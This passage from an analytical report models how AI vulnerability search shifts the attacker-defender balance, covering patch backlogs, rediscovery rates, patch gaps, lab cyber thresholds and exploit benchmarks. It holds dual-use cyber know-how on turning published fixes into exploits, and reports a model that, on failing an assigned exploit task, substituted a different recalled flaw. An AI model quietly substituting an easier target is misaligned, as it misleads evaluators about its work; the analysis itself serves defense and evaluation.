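Pesoli and colleagues explain that review is hard to speed up because a maintainer has to understand a security fix's effects before accepting it. The fix can change how a program treats errors, old file formats or other software that depends on it. One such patch is manageable, but a hundred create what Pesoli and colleagues call a comprehension problem. They recommend that each patch come with a test, an explanation of the rule the old code broke, and a note on what else might stop working.

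Incomplete patches quickly come back for more work. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, people use AI to look for similar mistakes and for anything the fixes missed. This violates the growth models' assumptions that repairs always work and that fixing one flaw does not lead people to others.

Suppose a quarter of the fixes in the worked example fail and the flaws rejoin the backlog. Maintainers who make 40 fixes a month then remove only 30 flaws.

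| Fixes attempted per month | Share that fail | Peak backlog | Month of peak | Month cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 580 | 11 | 45 |
| 40 | 25% | 706 | 14 | 90 |
| 80 | None | 270 | 5 | 14 |
| 80 | 25% | 399 | 8 | 22 |

At the original capacity, a 25% failure rate doubles the time needed to clear the backlog. If an AI system doubled the number of fixes and a quarter of them failed, clearing the backlog would still take half as long as it would at the original capacity with no failures. This assumes that people could review 80 fixes a month and that the failures were noticed. Unnoticed failures are worse than noticed ones because everyone believes the flaw is gone.

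### Attackers who attract more attackers

In Faghani's model, the backlog clears if maintainers can fix flaws faster than developers add them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) finds that this may not be enough when attackers are working on the unfixed flaws. The paper combines a repair queue with a branching process, a model in which each member of a population can produce more members. The members are attackers. Each attacker working on a flaw draws in others at a constant rate and leaves after exploiting the flaw once.

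The number of attackers on an unpatched flaw therefore tends to grow exponentially, at a rate κ equal to the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. Meanwhile the chance that the flaw is still unpatched shrinks exponentially. Two delays determine how fast it shrinks. Defenders find the flaw at rate b, and they get it through the repair queue at rate μ − η, the capacity left over after dealing with new flaws. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

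κ < b and κ < μ − η.

If either condition fails, attackers multiply faster than a flaw's chance of staying unpatched falls, and the average number of exploits per flaw is infinite. Most flaws would still see few exploits or none, but a small number would stay unpatched for so long, and be exploited so many times, that they would drive the average up without limit. Slightly more capacity than the flow of new flaws requires is enough to clear Faghani's backlog eventually, but keeping this average finite requires spare capacity that exceeds the attackers' growth rate.

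In the paper's main example, attackers grow at 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25, and spare repair capacity is 0.20. The average flaw is exploited 34 times. Cosandal and colleagues then assume that AI doubles both sides' abilities. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50, but attackers now grow at 0.55, faster than defenders find flaws, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

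This result depends heavily on which rates they left unchanged. They kept the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on at 0.25, so doubling the rate of attraction more than tripled the attackers' growth. If AI also doubles the speed of exploitation, their formula gives an average of about 7 exploits, well below the original 34. If developers add flaws twice as fast as well, every rate in the model has doubled, so the same events happen at twice the speed and the average returns to 34. The example shows that equal improvements on both sides need not cancel out, but it gives no reason to expect attackers to gain an advantage.

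The paper proves that, when b + μ is fixed, defenders do best if the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity. This assumes that speeding up discovery takes the same resources as speeding up repair by the same amount, which is no longer realistic. Even without that assumption, the slower stage sets the limit, and in Glasswing that stage is repair.

The model describes a steady state, in which flaws enter the repair queue at the same average rate as developers create them. It therefore leaves out the surge of old flaws that AI has found, during which waits would be longer than the model predicts. It also assumes that attackers never lose interest in a flaw. In a second version by Cosandal and colleagues, each flaw becomes less attractive to attackers over time, and the expected number of exploits stays finite, though possibly large, however slowly maintainers work.

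## Whether attackers or defenders gain as searches near completion

An attacker can rely on a flaw only until the defender fixes it. What counts, then, is the set of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker finds a flaw that the defender misses with probability p(1 − p), so the attacker can expect to hold

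Np(1 − p)

zero-days. With N = 100, the results are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If an attacker and a defender search independently and at the same pace, the expected number of zero-days, meaning flaws that only the attacker has found, rises until each side has found half the flaws, then falls. In software with 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to hold nine zero-days when each side has found 10% of the flaws and also when each has found 90%, but has to find 10 flaws in the first case and 90 in the second. An attacker who needs only one zero-day can still expect to succeed very late in the search.

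The two sides rarely have equal budgets. If the attacker finds a share p_A of the N flaws and the defender finds a share p_D, the attacker holds N·p_A(1 − p_D) zero-days. With N = 100, an attacker who finds 10% of the flaws while the defender finds 90% has one zero-day. If the shares are reversed, the attacker has 81. Even with an unlimited budget, the attacker can't hold more than the N(1 − p_D) flaws that the defender missed.

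Defenders also benefit from each other's work, because one patch protects everyone who installs it. If ten defenders each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, together they find about 65. An attacker who also finds 10% is then left with an average of 3.5 zero-days, compared with nine against a single defender. Schneier (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that attackers can likewise use one flaw against many targets.

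It is doubtful that the two sides find flaws independently. If each side finds a fraction p of the N flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their finds, the attacker holds Np(1 − p)(1 − ρ) zero-days. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. The attacker holds 25 zero-days if the finds are independent. If both sides find 80% of the same half of the flaws and 20% of the other half, the number drops to 16. If each side finds 80% of a different half and 20% of the rest, it rises to 34.

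Correlation helps the defender most when the defender can find every flaw the attacker can. The defender then only has to find all of those flaws, and the harder ones do no harm until attackers get a better model.

How many flaws the attacker finds first also depends on timing. If both sides start on the same day and search at the same speed, the attacker will be first to about 50 of the 100 flaws, even if the defender eventually finds them all. Doubling the defender's speed lowers this to 33. If the speeds are equal but the defender finds 90% of the flaws before the attacker starts, it falls to five. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla believes early access to the strongest models gave it this kind of head start. A head start helps less if the fixes wait in a backlog, as most of Project Glasswing's reports have.

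### Offense first, defense later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They measured effort in units that each yield one expected discovery. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

When both sides put in the same effort, this is Np(1 − p) again, with p equal to each side's effort divided by N. The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

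They also calculate how much effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day. If there are 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, the attacker needs only two units of effort, a twenty-fifth of what the defender used. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs ten units. If the defender has found 99, the attacker has to find all 100, and beyond that no amount of effort is enough.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. An attacker can break through gaps in the front when the armies are small, but once they are large enough, the defender can cover every point. They doubt that missile defense works this way. Each interceptor can miss, and a defender probably can't fire enough of them to stop every missile, so more missiles on both sides would mean more hits.

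For software, the question is whether defenders can find all the vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe say their result holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, including diminishing returns. If the pool of vulnerabilities is finite, the result does hold eventually, but how long that takes depends on the discovery curve.

The connection is exact under Miller's account of discovery. Take a flaw that both sides find at rate r per unit of effort. The attacker finds it with probability 1 − exp(−rA), and the defender misses it with probability exp(−rD). Multiplying the two gives exp(−rD) − exp(−r(A + D)). Adding this up over all flaws gives

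expected zero-days = m(A + D) − m(D),

where m is the discovery curve. The attacker's zero-days are therefore as many as the defender would find by adding the attacker's effort to its own. The table applies this to the Goel-Okumoto, Littlewood and Musa-Okumoto curves that began at ten flaws per unit of effort and were almost impossible to tell apart early on.

| Effort by each side | Goel-Okumoto (total 100) | Littlewood (total 184) | Musa-Okumoto (no total) |
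|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 21 | 52 |
| 500 | 0 | 3 | 58 |

On the Goel-Okumoto curve, the defender has almost won after 50 units of effort. On the Littlewood curve, the attacker still has 21 zero-days at that point, and the defender needs about ten times that effort to reduce them to three. On the Musa-Okumoto curve, the attacker's zero-days never decrease but level off at about 59, the number that each doubling of effort adds.

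Power-law growth is worse for the defender. If the number of vulnerabilities found grows as effort to the power α, a defender who puts in the same effort as the attacker is always unaware of a share 2^α − 1 of the attacker's finds. For the exponents of 0.23 to 0.54 measured in AI searches, that share is 17% to 45%, and the number of zero-days keeps rising as both sides increase their effort. Those measurements come from fairly short searches, so they don't rule out a later defensive phase, but defenders would be unwise to count on one while their finds are still growing this way.

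Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might bring forward the point where more searching helps defenders, by making the two sides more likely to find the same vulnerabilities. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, since more searching helps attackers at first and more overlap helps defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cautions that the long-term benefit to defenders assumes companies invest in defense. An organization that spends nothing on it stays at p_D = 0, where every improvement in searching helps only the attacker.

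### Speed and creativity

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, treated faster searching and more creative searching as separate improvements. They wrote the rate of discovery at time t as

R = C·t^(−s),

where C sets the initial rate and s measures how quickly it falls. (They call the exponent α, but it equals one minus the α used above.) If s is greater than 1, the searcher runs dry. If s is less than 1, the total keeps growing, and a small s describes what they call a creative searcher.

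Their baseline is a group of people in a bug-bounty program, with C = 6 per week and s = 0.4. They compared it with two AI systems, one that has the same exponent but works ten times as fast, and another that starts at the human rate but has s = 0.04. The table gives the totals these values imply, assuming that a system working ten times as fast does ten weeks of searching in one.

| Searcher | First week | First year | Ten years |
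|---|---|---|---|
| People in a bug-bounty program | 10 | 107 | 426 |
| Faster AI | 40 | 426 | 1,700 |
| More creative AI | 6 | 278 | 2,530 |

Lohn and Jackson conclude that speed helps a defender who wants to remove flaws before release, while creativity could be counterproductive because searchers would keep finding new flaws for years. Estimates of how much two searchers' finds overlap strengthen this conclusion. If an attacker and a defender both had s = 0.04 and put in equal effort, about 95% of the attacker's finds would be unknown to the defender. For searchers like those in the bug-bounty program, the figure is about 52%. These results assume a practically unlimited pool of flaws. Lohn and Jackson accept that real programs have a finite number, but expected it to be many years before the limit became noticeable.

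Their fourth searcher, a black-box fuzzer, stops finding bugs within months, but this result appears to come from confusing two quantities. They used an exponent of 2 to 4 from Zhao and Liu as the rate of finding bugs, but in Zhao and Liu it describes how rare the bugs are. Converted to a rate, Zhao and Liu's values give an s of about 0.55 for ffmpeg and 0.72 for jpegtran. Both are below 1, so the fuzzer should also keep finding bugs, though more slowly than the people did.

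### How often two people find the same flaw

In a given period, defenders find a share p_D of an attacker's stock of zero-days. Researchers call such independent finds rediscovery. Two studies from 2017 measured it and got quite different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-days and their exploits from a private collection. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock, according to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017). Over 90 days or less, the figure was under 1%. Ablon told Threatpost that the low rate had surprised the researchers (*Zero days have staying power*).

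Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They counted high- and critical-severity flaws that at least two parties had reported, and also included medium-severity flaws for the encryption library OpenSSL.

| Software | Flaws in the sample | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | – | – | 14% |
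| Android, July 2015 to November 2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 12.7%. An earlier version of the study gave rates for Chrome and Firefox that were about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted repeats that Google's crash-sorting system had generated. Earlier estimates by other researchers were lower. Ozment found just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins, and another group found 4.6% for Chrome.

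The gap between the two 2017 studies is wider than the gap between their headline figures, 5.7% for RAND and 12.7% for Herr and colleagues. Herr and colleagues compare these as annual rates, but their own figure is the share of all vulnerability records that have a second report. People seldom report a flaw again once it is public, so most flaws had much less than a year to be rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, that means at least 6.5% of flaws were rediscovered within one month, compared with RAND's figure of less than 1% within three months.

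The choice of flaws probably explains much of this. Bounty hunters look at the same popular products, often with the same tools, and report whatever they find. The private collection held flaws that people had thought worth turning into exploits and keeping secret, and those flaws may have been harder to find. Both studies also miss anyone who found a flaw and didn't disclose it, including other attackers.

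RAND's figures show how much the period matters. If outsiders found a steady 5.7% of flaws a year, the average zero-day would last about 17 years. But Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives an average of 6.9 years, and Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 18 months and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. One likely reason is that outsiders find the easy flaws early, so an established stock consists mostly of hard ones that they seldom find.

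At RAND's rate, defenders were far below the point where more searching by both sides starts to help them. If each side found 6% of the flaws, doubling both shares would raise the attacker's zero-days from 5.6 to 10.6 per hundred flaws. Both studies are weak evidence about the present because their data predate AI searchers. Google's two systems for searching V8 overlapped by 25% or 60%, depending on the method, which suggests that rediscovery may now be much more common, at least in heavily searched code.

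### Sparse flaws and dense searching

Security researchers have long argued over whether software has few enough flaws that people could find and fix nearly all of them. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough that a government could buy all the available ones and publish them. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the ones that are easy to find would still make software much safer.

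Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, quotes both and takes a more pessimistic view, based on the theory of computing. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they follow a security rule. So no tool can list all the flaws in every program. Spring concludes that undiscovered flaws are essentially unlimited, and favors spending on quick patch distribution and on systems that can withstand attacks.

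The theorem is a weak basis for that conclusion. It rules out a single method for verifying every program, but people can still prove particular programs correct, and a program that nobody can verify might have only a few flaws. Spring is also counting the states in which a program breaks a rule. A single mistake in the code can produce an unlimited number of these states, which one patch can remove. Growth models instead count the mistakes, which are finite in any fixed program.

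It is harder to answer Spring's argument that whether a behavior is a flaw depends on the security rules of whoever runs the program. For example, answering queries from anyone is a vulnerability in a DNS server meant only for local use, but not in one meant to be public. The total number of vulnerabilities can therefore change without any change to the code, as it did when curl raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability.

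Chauvin (2026) uses "sparse" and "dense" to describe the searching rather than the flaws. Chauvin argues that skilled labor used to be so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the available code. They seldom found the same flaws, which favored attackers. Fuzzing did not change this much, because setting it up for each program also takes labor, and much important code never got proper coverage. AI agents need little setup, so defenders can search nearly everything. Chauvin expects this dense searching to eventually leave attackers with few or no zero-days, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027.

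The direction of the argument is right if detection probabilities are fairly high. But even at his own estimate of 70 to 80% of severe flaws found, which looked too high for Linux, defenders would be only a little past the point where attackers hold the most zero-days. If attackers independently found the same share, they would hold 16 to 21 zero-days per hundred flaws, compared with a maximum of 25.

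Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who use the same model to find many of the same flaws, which would reduce those numbers. But attackers can choose a different model. An attacker using OpenAI's model would have found 81 Firefox flaws that no one else knew about.

### Published patches

The calculation so far assumes that attackers can no longer use a flaw as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, the defender publishes a fix, which shows attackers where the flaw is, and users install it later. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap.

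Lohn and Jackson modelled the race between attackers and defenders after a flaw is disclosed, using data from before AI could write exploits. Developers had a patch ready at disclosure for 78% of flaws. The model covers the other 22%, where attackers and developers start work at the same time. It assumes that half of all systems install a patch within about 100 days of its release, and it uses a public database to estimate how quickly exploits are written. In the model, the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

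Writing patches instantly would improve these figures only slightly, because installation causes most of the delay. Writing exploits instantly would make every system exploitable at first. If a patch were also ready on the first day, 81% of systems would still be unpatched after 30 days at the model's installation rate. If people installed patches five times as fast, 35% would be.

Exploit writing is now close to that extreme for some software. In 2017, RAND's median time to write an exploit was 22 days, according to FCW. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* on experiments by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the release that contains them. Working from security fixes published this way, the model produced an attack on each of the six Firefox versions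 released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

The $1,000 excludes preparation, which brought the total to more than $100,000. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The experiments still show that defenders' fixes can reveal flaws to attackers who lack the skill or money to find them on their own.

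Mozilla made the same observation that month. Antipov reports that Mozilla had found signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some already fixed flaws that stronger models had discovered. Since February Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, so attackers had many more fixes to study. At the autumn rate of about 67 fixes a week, someone who updates four weeks late is missing around 270.

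If defenders publish fixes for everything they find, attackers can use any flaw that either side finds against a device that never gets updates. The expected number of usable flaws is then N(1 − (1 − p)²).

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if patched at once | Usable flaws if never patched |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

The same amount of searching that cuts the number of usable flaws in a well-maintained system from 25 to nine raises it from 75 to 99 in an abandoned one. Rescorla raised this objection in 2004, but attackers can now use what researchers publish much more easily. Technology Decisions notes that RAND called flaws in code that nobody maintains any more "immortal". Schneier is most worried about internet-connected devices and industrial equipment, where software is often old and sometimes impossible to patch.

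Until recently, attackers' shortage of labor limited the damage. Chauvin notes that in 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, while about 4,000 received a critical rating. He thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to use the rest. AI removes much of that protection, and the harm falls on those who are slow to update their software.

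Defenders can make it harder to exploit a bug between the time its fix becomes public and the time users get the update. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla keeps reports of fixed security bugs private until most users have the update, although the changed code is public. According to Antipov, Mozilla has moved to weekly updates and now withholds the tests that check each fix until it ships. Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly is fast enough, since their attacks took less than two days. Keeping the source code secret may not help for long either. Ament and colleagues cite an Anthropic demonstration in which Mythos worked from compiled Windows code.

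Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes. An attacker usually needs two flaws to take over Firefox, one in the part that displays web pages and another in the sandbox that isolates that part from the rest of the computer. If Mozilla releases fixes for the two layers at different times, a published fix reveals at most one of the two flaws the attacker needs.

Layers also make the end of a search much safer. Suppose the 100 flaws are split evenly between the two layers and each side finds 99% of them. The attacker then has a 63% chance of having at least one zero-day, but only a 15% chance of having at least one in each layer.

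### New code and unsearched code

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors overall, since the aim is to shift it toward defense either way. The answer differs between products. Defenders gain from better searching when they have already found most of what attackers could find and can get fixes to users within days. Firefox may be approaching that position. A home router that gets no updates becomes less safe each time someone publishes a flaw in it. An office that installs patches after a month of testing may gain or lose, depending on how many attackers study the fixes.

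Even the best-placed defender cannot finish removing flaws while developers keep adding new code. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves this for attacks on AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to software flaws. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing finds each open one with probability at least ε, and repairs always work and last. The chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With N = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound falls below 5% after about 75 rounds. If new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders can still close each one eventually, but at every moment some attack may be open.

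How many zero-days this gives attackers depends on speed. Suppose developers add η flaws a month, and each side finds any given flaw at a rate of d per month. The attacker gets to half of the flaws first and then keeps each for an average of 1/d months, so at any time the attacker holds about

η/(2d)

zero-days. With 20 new flaws a month and d = 0.2, that is 50. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, it drops to five. Equal improvements therefore favor the defender here, provided that fixes keep up with discoveries.

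A defender who catches 90% of new flaws before release also cuts the attacker's 50 zero-days to five, without publishing a fix that reveals the flaws. This is why Schneier expects new software to favor defenders. The advantage disappears if AI coding tools add flaws faster than pre-release checks remove them.

Attackers can also search code that defenders have not searched. Suppose finds grow in proportion to effort, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, and the defender and attacker each have the resources to find 50 of 100 flaws. If the defender spreads the work evenly over the code, the attacker gets 25 zero-days. If the defender instead finds every flaw in one half of the code and ignores the other, an attacker who knows this searches only the other half and gets 50.

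Defenders sometimes reveal which code they have not searched. Chauvin notes that Google's OSS-Fuzz service publishes reports of which code its fuzzers reach, and says that attackers concentrate on the rest. However, spreading the search evenly makes sense only if flaws do equal harm wherever they are. OpenAI's agents had good reason to start with the 7% of the Linux kernel that ordinary users can most easily reach. The danger comes from exposed code that defenders leave off their list of what to search, such as an old driver that still loads by default.

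## Which curves would signal dangerous offensive capability

A defender who has found every flaw that one model can find is exposed again when attackers get a better model. AI companies therefore test new models before release and compare the results with written thresholds. Those thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and discovery curves could add how often it succeeds and at what cost.

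### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant levels for cybersecurity. TechInformed summarises the lower one, High, as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems over a network, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the higher one, Critical, as the ability either to find zero-days and write working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

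OpenAI's threshold does not use a discovery curve, because neither of its conditions includes the number of flaws, their cost or how results grow with effort. Google DeepMind came closer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which set a cyber threshold at cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at that time listed cyber operations as something to investigate but set no formal threshold. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies mostly assess their own models against such thresholds.

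OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in July. In September GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and in November GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, received the same rating. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the security lab Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, although GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. The tests of Astra are therefore a large part of the case for both ratings.

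OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. In the first test, Astra received a widely used browser's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 assistant agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In the second test, Astra found several zero-days in a hardened operating-system kernel and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

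Two successes are weak evidence about "many" hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may define "hardened" more loosely. Applying the threshold cautiously still makes sense, because a test can show only the minimum a model can do.

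The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes whole attacks on a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A test whose success rate jumps from 0% to 100% between one model and the next gives no advance warning. Five measurements based on discovery curves might give earlier warning.

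### New finds in code that an older model has searched

After a defender has run one model on a codebase until it finds almost nothing new, a newer model may still find flaws the defender has missed. An attacker with early access to the newer model could exploit them. To measure how much more the newer model finds, an evaluator can give both models the same additional budget on the same code and count the new flaws each one finds.

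The new model may have a high count only because it is faster, not because it can find flaws the old one never would. If the old model has already used effort T, a new model that is k times as fast but can find the same flaws should find m(T + kE) − m(T) new ones with effort E. The table applies this to the three curves used earlier, with T and E both at 50 units and k at 10.

| Curve | New flaws, old model | New flaws, model ten times as fast |
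|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto (total 100) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Littlewood (total 184) | 21 | 44 |
| Musa-Okumoto (no total) | 52 | 191 |

The alarming case is a new model that finds many flaws the old one misses even with ten times the budget. If the old model has truly reached saturation, as on the Goel-Okumoto curve, speed alone would reveal no more flaws, so even ten new ones would mean that the reachable pool has grown. If the old model still has a long tail of hard flaws to find, the new one can look far superior just because it is faster. That matters too, but an attacker could already have got the same result by spending ten times as much on the old model.

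A model can cause a false alarm by recalling a published flaw instead of finding a new one. In one benchmark task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. A new model's training data may likewise describe flaws in an old copy of the code, so only flaws still unknown at the time of the test should count. Changes to the code or to the harness, meaning the tools and workflow around the model, would also spoil the comparison.

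No published comparison meets all these conditions. OpenAI's searches of Linux found 166 exploitable flaws in July and 948 in October, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) says that both used the same research harness. But the October budget was 2.4 times as large, and nothing suggests that the July search had stopped finding new flaws. Between the two searches, according to The Hacker News (2026), the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could lead to privilege escalation in an unnamed popular kernel. If that kernel was Linux, part of the rise from 166 to 948 may have come from specialised training rather than a new model generation.

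Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and only one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest steps and took full control of ten programs, the highest step. Its lead was much larger for serious results than for crashes in general. These are counts of crashes rather than distinct flaws, though, and one run per entry point is far from saturation.

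OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days, so memorization can hardly help. Astra succeeded on ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. This is good evidence of a large improvement between models, but many more attempts by Sol would be needed to show whether it cannot succeed on the other nine or would succeed only rarely.

### Finds that rise in proportion to compute

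If a searcher finds m₁ flaws with effort E₁ and m₂ with effort E₂, the exponent between those two points is

α = ln(m₂/m₁) / ln(E₂/E₁).

If the number of flaws found follows a power law in compute, an exponent α of 1 means that doubling the compute doubles the number found. Such a searcher is far from exhausting the flaws it can find, and a defender's earlier search gives little protection against it. The share of the attacker's finds that a defender with equal compute misses rises from 41% at α = 0.5 to 87% at α = 0.9.

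Every growth model starts with an exponent close to 1, so a high value in a short search is normal. On the Goel-Okumoto curve with a total of 100, α is 0.93 between one and two units of effort but 0.45 between 10 and 20. An evaluator should worry when α stays near 1 after a long search of the same code. (Moving on to new files would keep it high anyway, as in OpenAI's run on Linux.)

Very small budgets can also be misleading because an agent that runs out of tokens while still reading code will find nothing. Lu and Chen classified how agents spent 777 million tokens across 200 attempts to find and trigger a flaw. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about possible flaws and how to trigger them took another 17.3%. Doubling a tiny budget could therefore more than double the number of finds, giving an α above 1, before returns start to diminish.

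Reading and reasoning also accounted for most of the obstacles in the 67 failed attempts, so agents can do a great deal of both without result. The agent Codex succeeded on eight of ten tasks without an added tool, all ten with one tool, and seven with another. Lu and Chen tried each combination of agent, method and task only once, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

A useful estimate of α requires a fair number of flaws. If a searcher finds 30 flaws with one budget and about 240 in a separate search with ten times as much, α is about 0.9, with a 95% range of roughly ±0.16 from chance alone. If the smaller search finds only ten flaws, the range is nearly ±0.3, which is too wide to distinguish 0.9 from 0.7.

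The AI searches measured so far had exponents from 0.23 to 0.54, all far from the alarming range. The UK institute's earlier tests of token budgets also point to diminishing returns. OpenAI's chart of scores on one exploit-writing benchmark shows that Astra does better than Sol with the same number of output tokens, especially in short attempts. But this benchmark, like the institute's tests, is a fixed list of tasks, so the chart can't show how long a search for unknown flaws would stay productive.

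### The price of the next flaw

An evaluator can estimate the marginal cost of finding a flaw by comparing results at two budgets and dividing the extra spending by the number of extra distinct, validated flaws. This cost is alarming when it is well below what an exploit for the same product would sell for, because people with no special skill can then afford to search.

An attacker needs flaws that the defender has not fixed. If finding the next flaw costs $5,000 and the defender has independently found and fixed 90% of the flaws, the attacker spends an average of $50,000 for each usable one. Comparing the cost of finding any flaw, fixed or not, with the price of a zero-day therefore makes attacks on well-searched software look cheaper than they are.

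After OpenAI's Linux run, finding the next exploitable flaw would have cost about $7,900 even if the whole pool held only 1,000. That is well below the $20,000 to $70,000 that contest prizes suggest. By this measure, the run was already alarming for a system whose defenders had not done a similar search. If defenders had fixed 90% of the same flaws, the cost would rise to $79,000, above the prize range.

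Prizes are a weak guide to what attackers would pay, and a gap between cost and price may just mean the price has not yet adjusted. Changes in tools and token prices can also lower the cost without any change in the model. Lu and Chen built a tool that helps agents keep track of what they have learned about the code. On 20 tasks, it cut total cost by 18.0% for one agent and 23.7% for another without reducing their success rates. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, but assumed the same price per token for both models. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much as Sol's, the saving disappears for the attacker, even though the model has improved.

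### The share of flaws that become exploits

Finding more flaws is less dangerous if the attacker can't turn them into exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) measured that step with 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. It must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. A second agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

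In spring 2026, with standard defenses switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 and GPT-5.5 on 120. Mythos did better on ordinary programs (107 to 71) and V8 (38 to 27), while GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel (22 to 12). Based on the average times, Mythos's failed attempts lasted about 112 of the 120 minutes allowed, so it might well have solved more with a longer limit. Switching the defenses on lowered both models' success rates substantially, but not to zero.

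The costs show how misleading it is to count only successful attempts. Wang and colleagues report the average cost per success and per attempt, and multiplying the cost per attempt by 898 gives the cost of the whole test.

| Model | Exploits | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost of whole test per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $23 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $9 | $436 |
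| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $4 | $1,435 |

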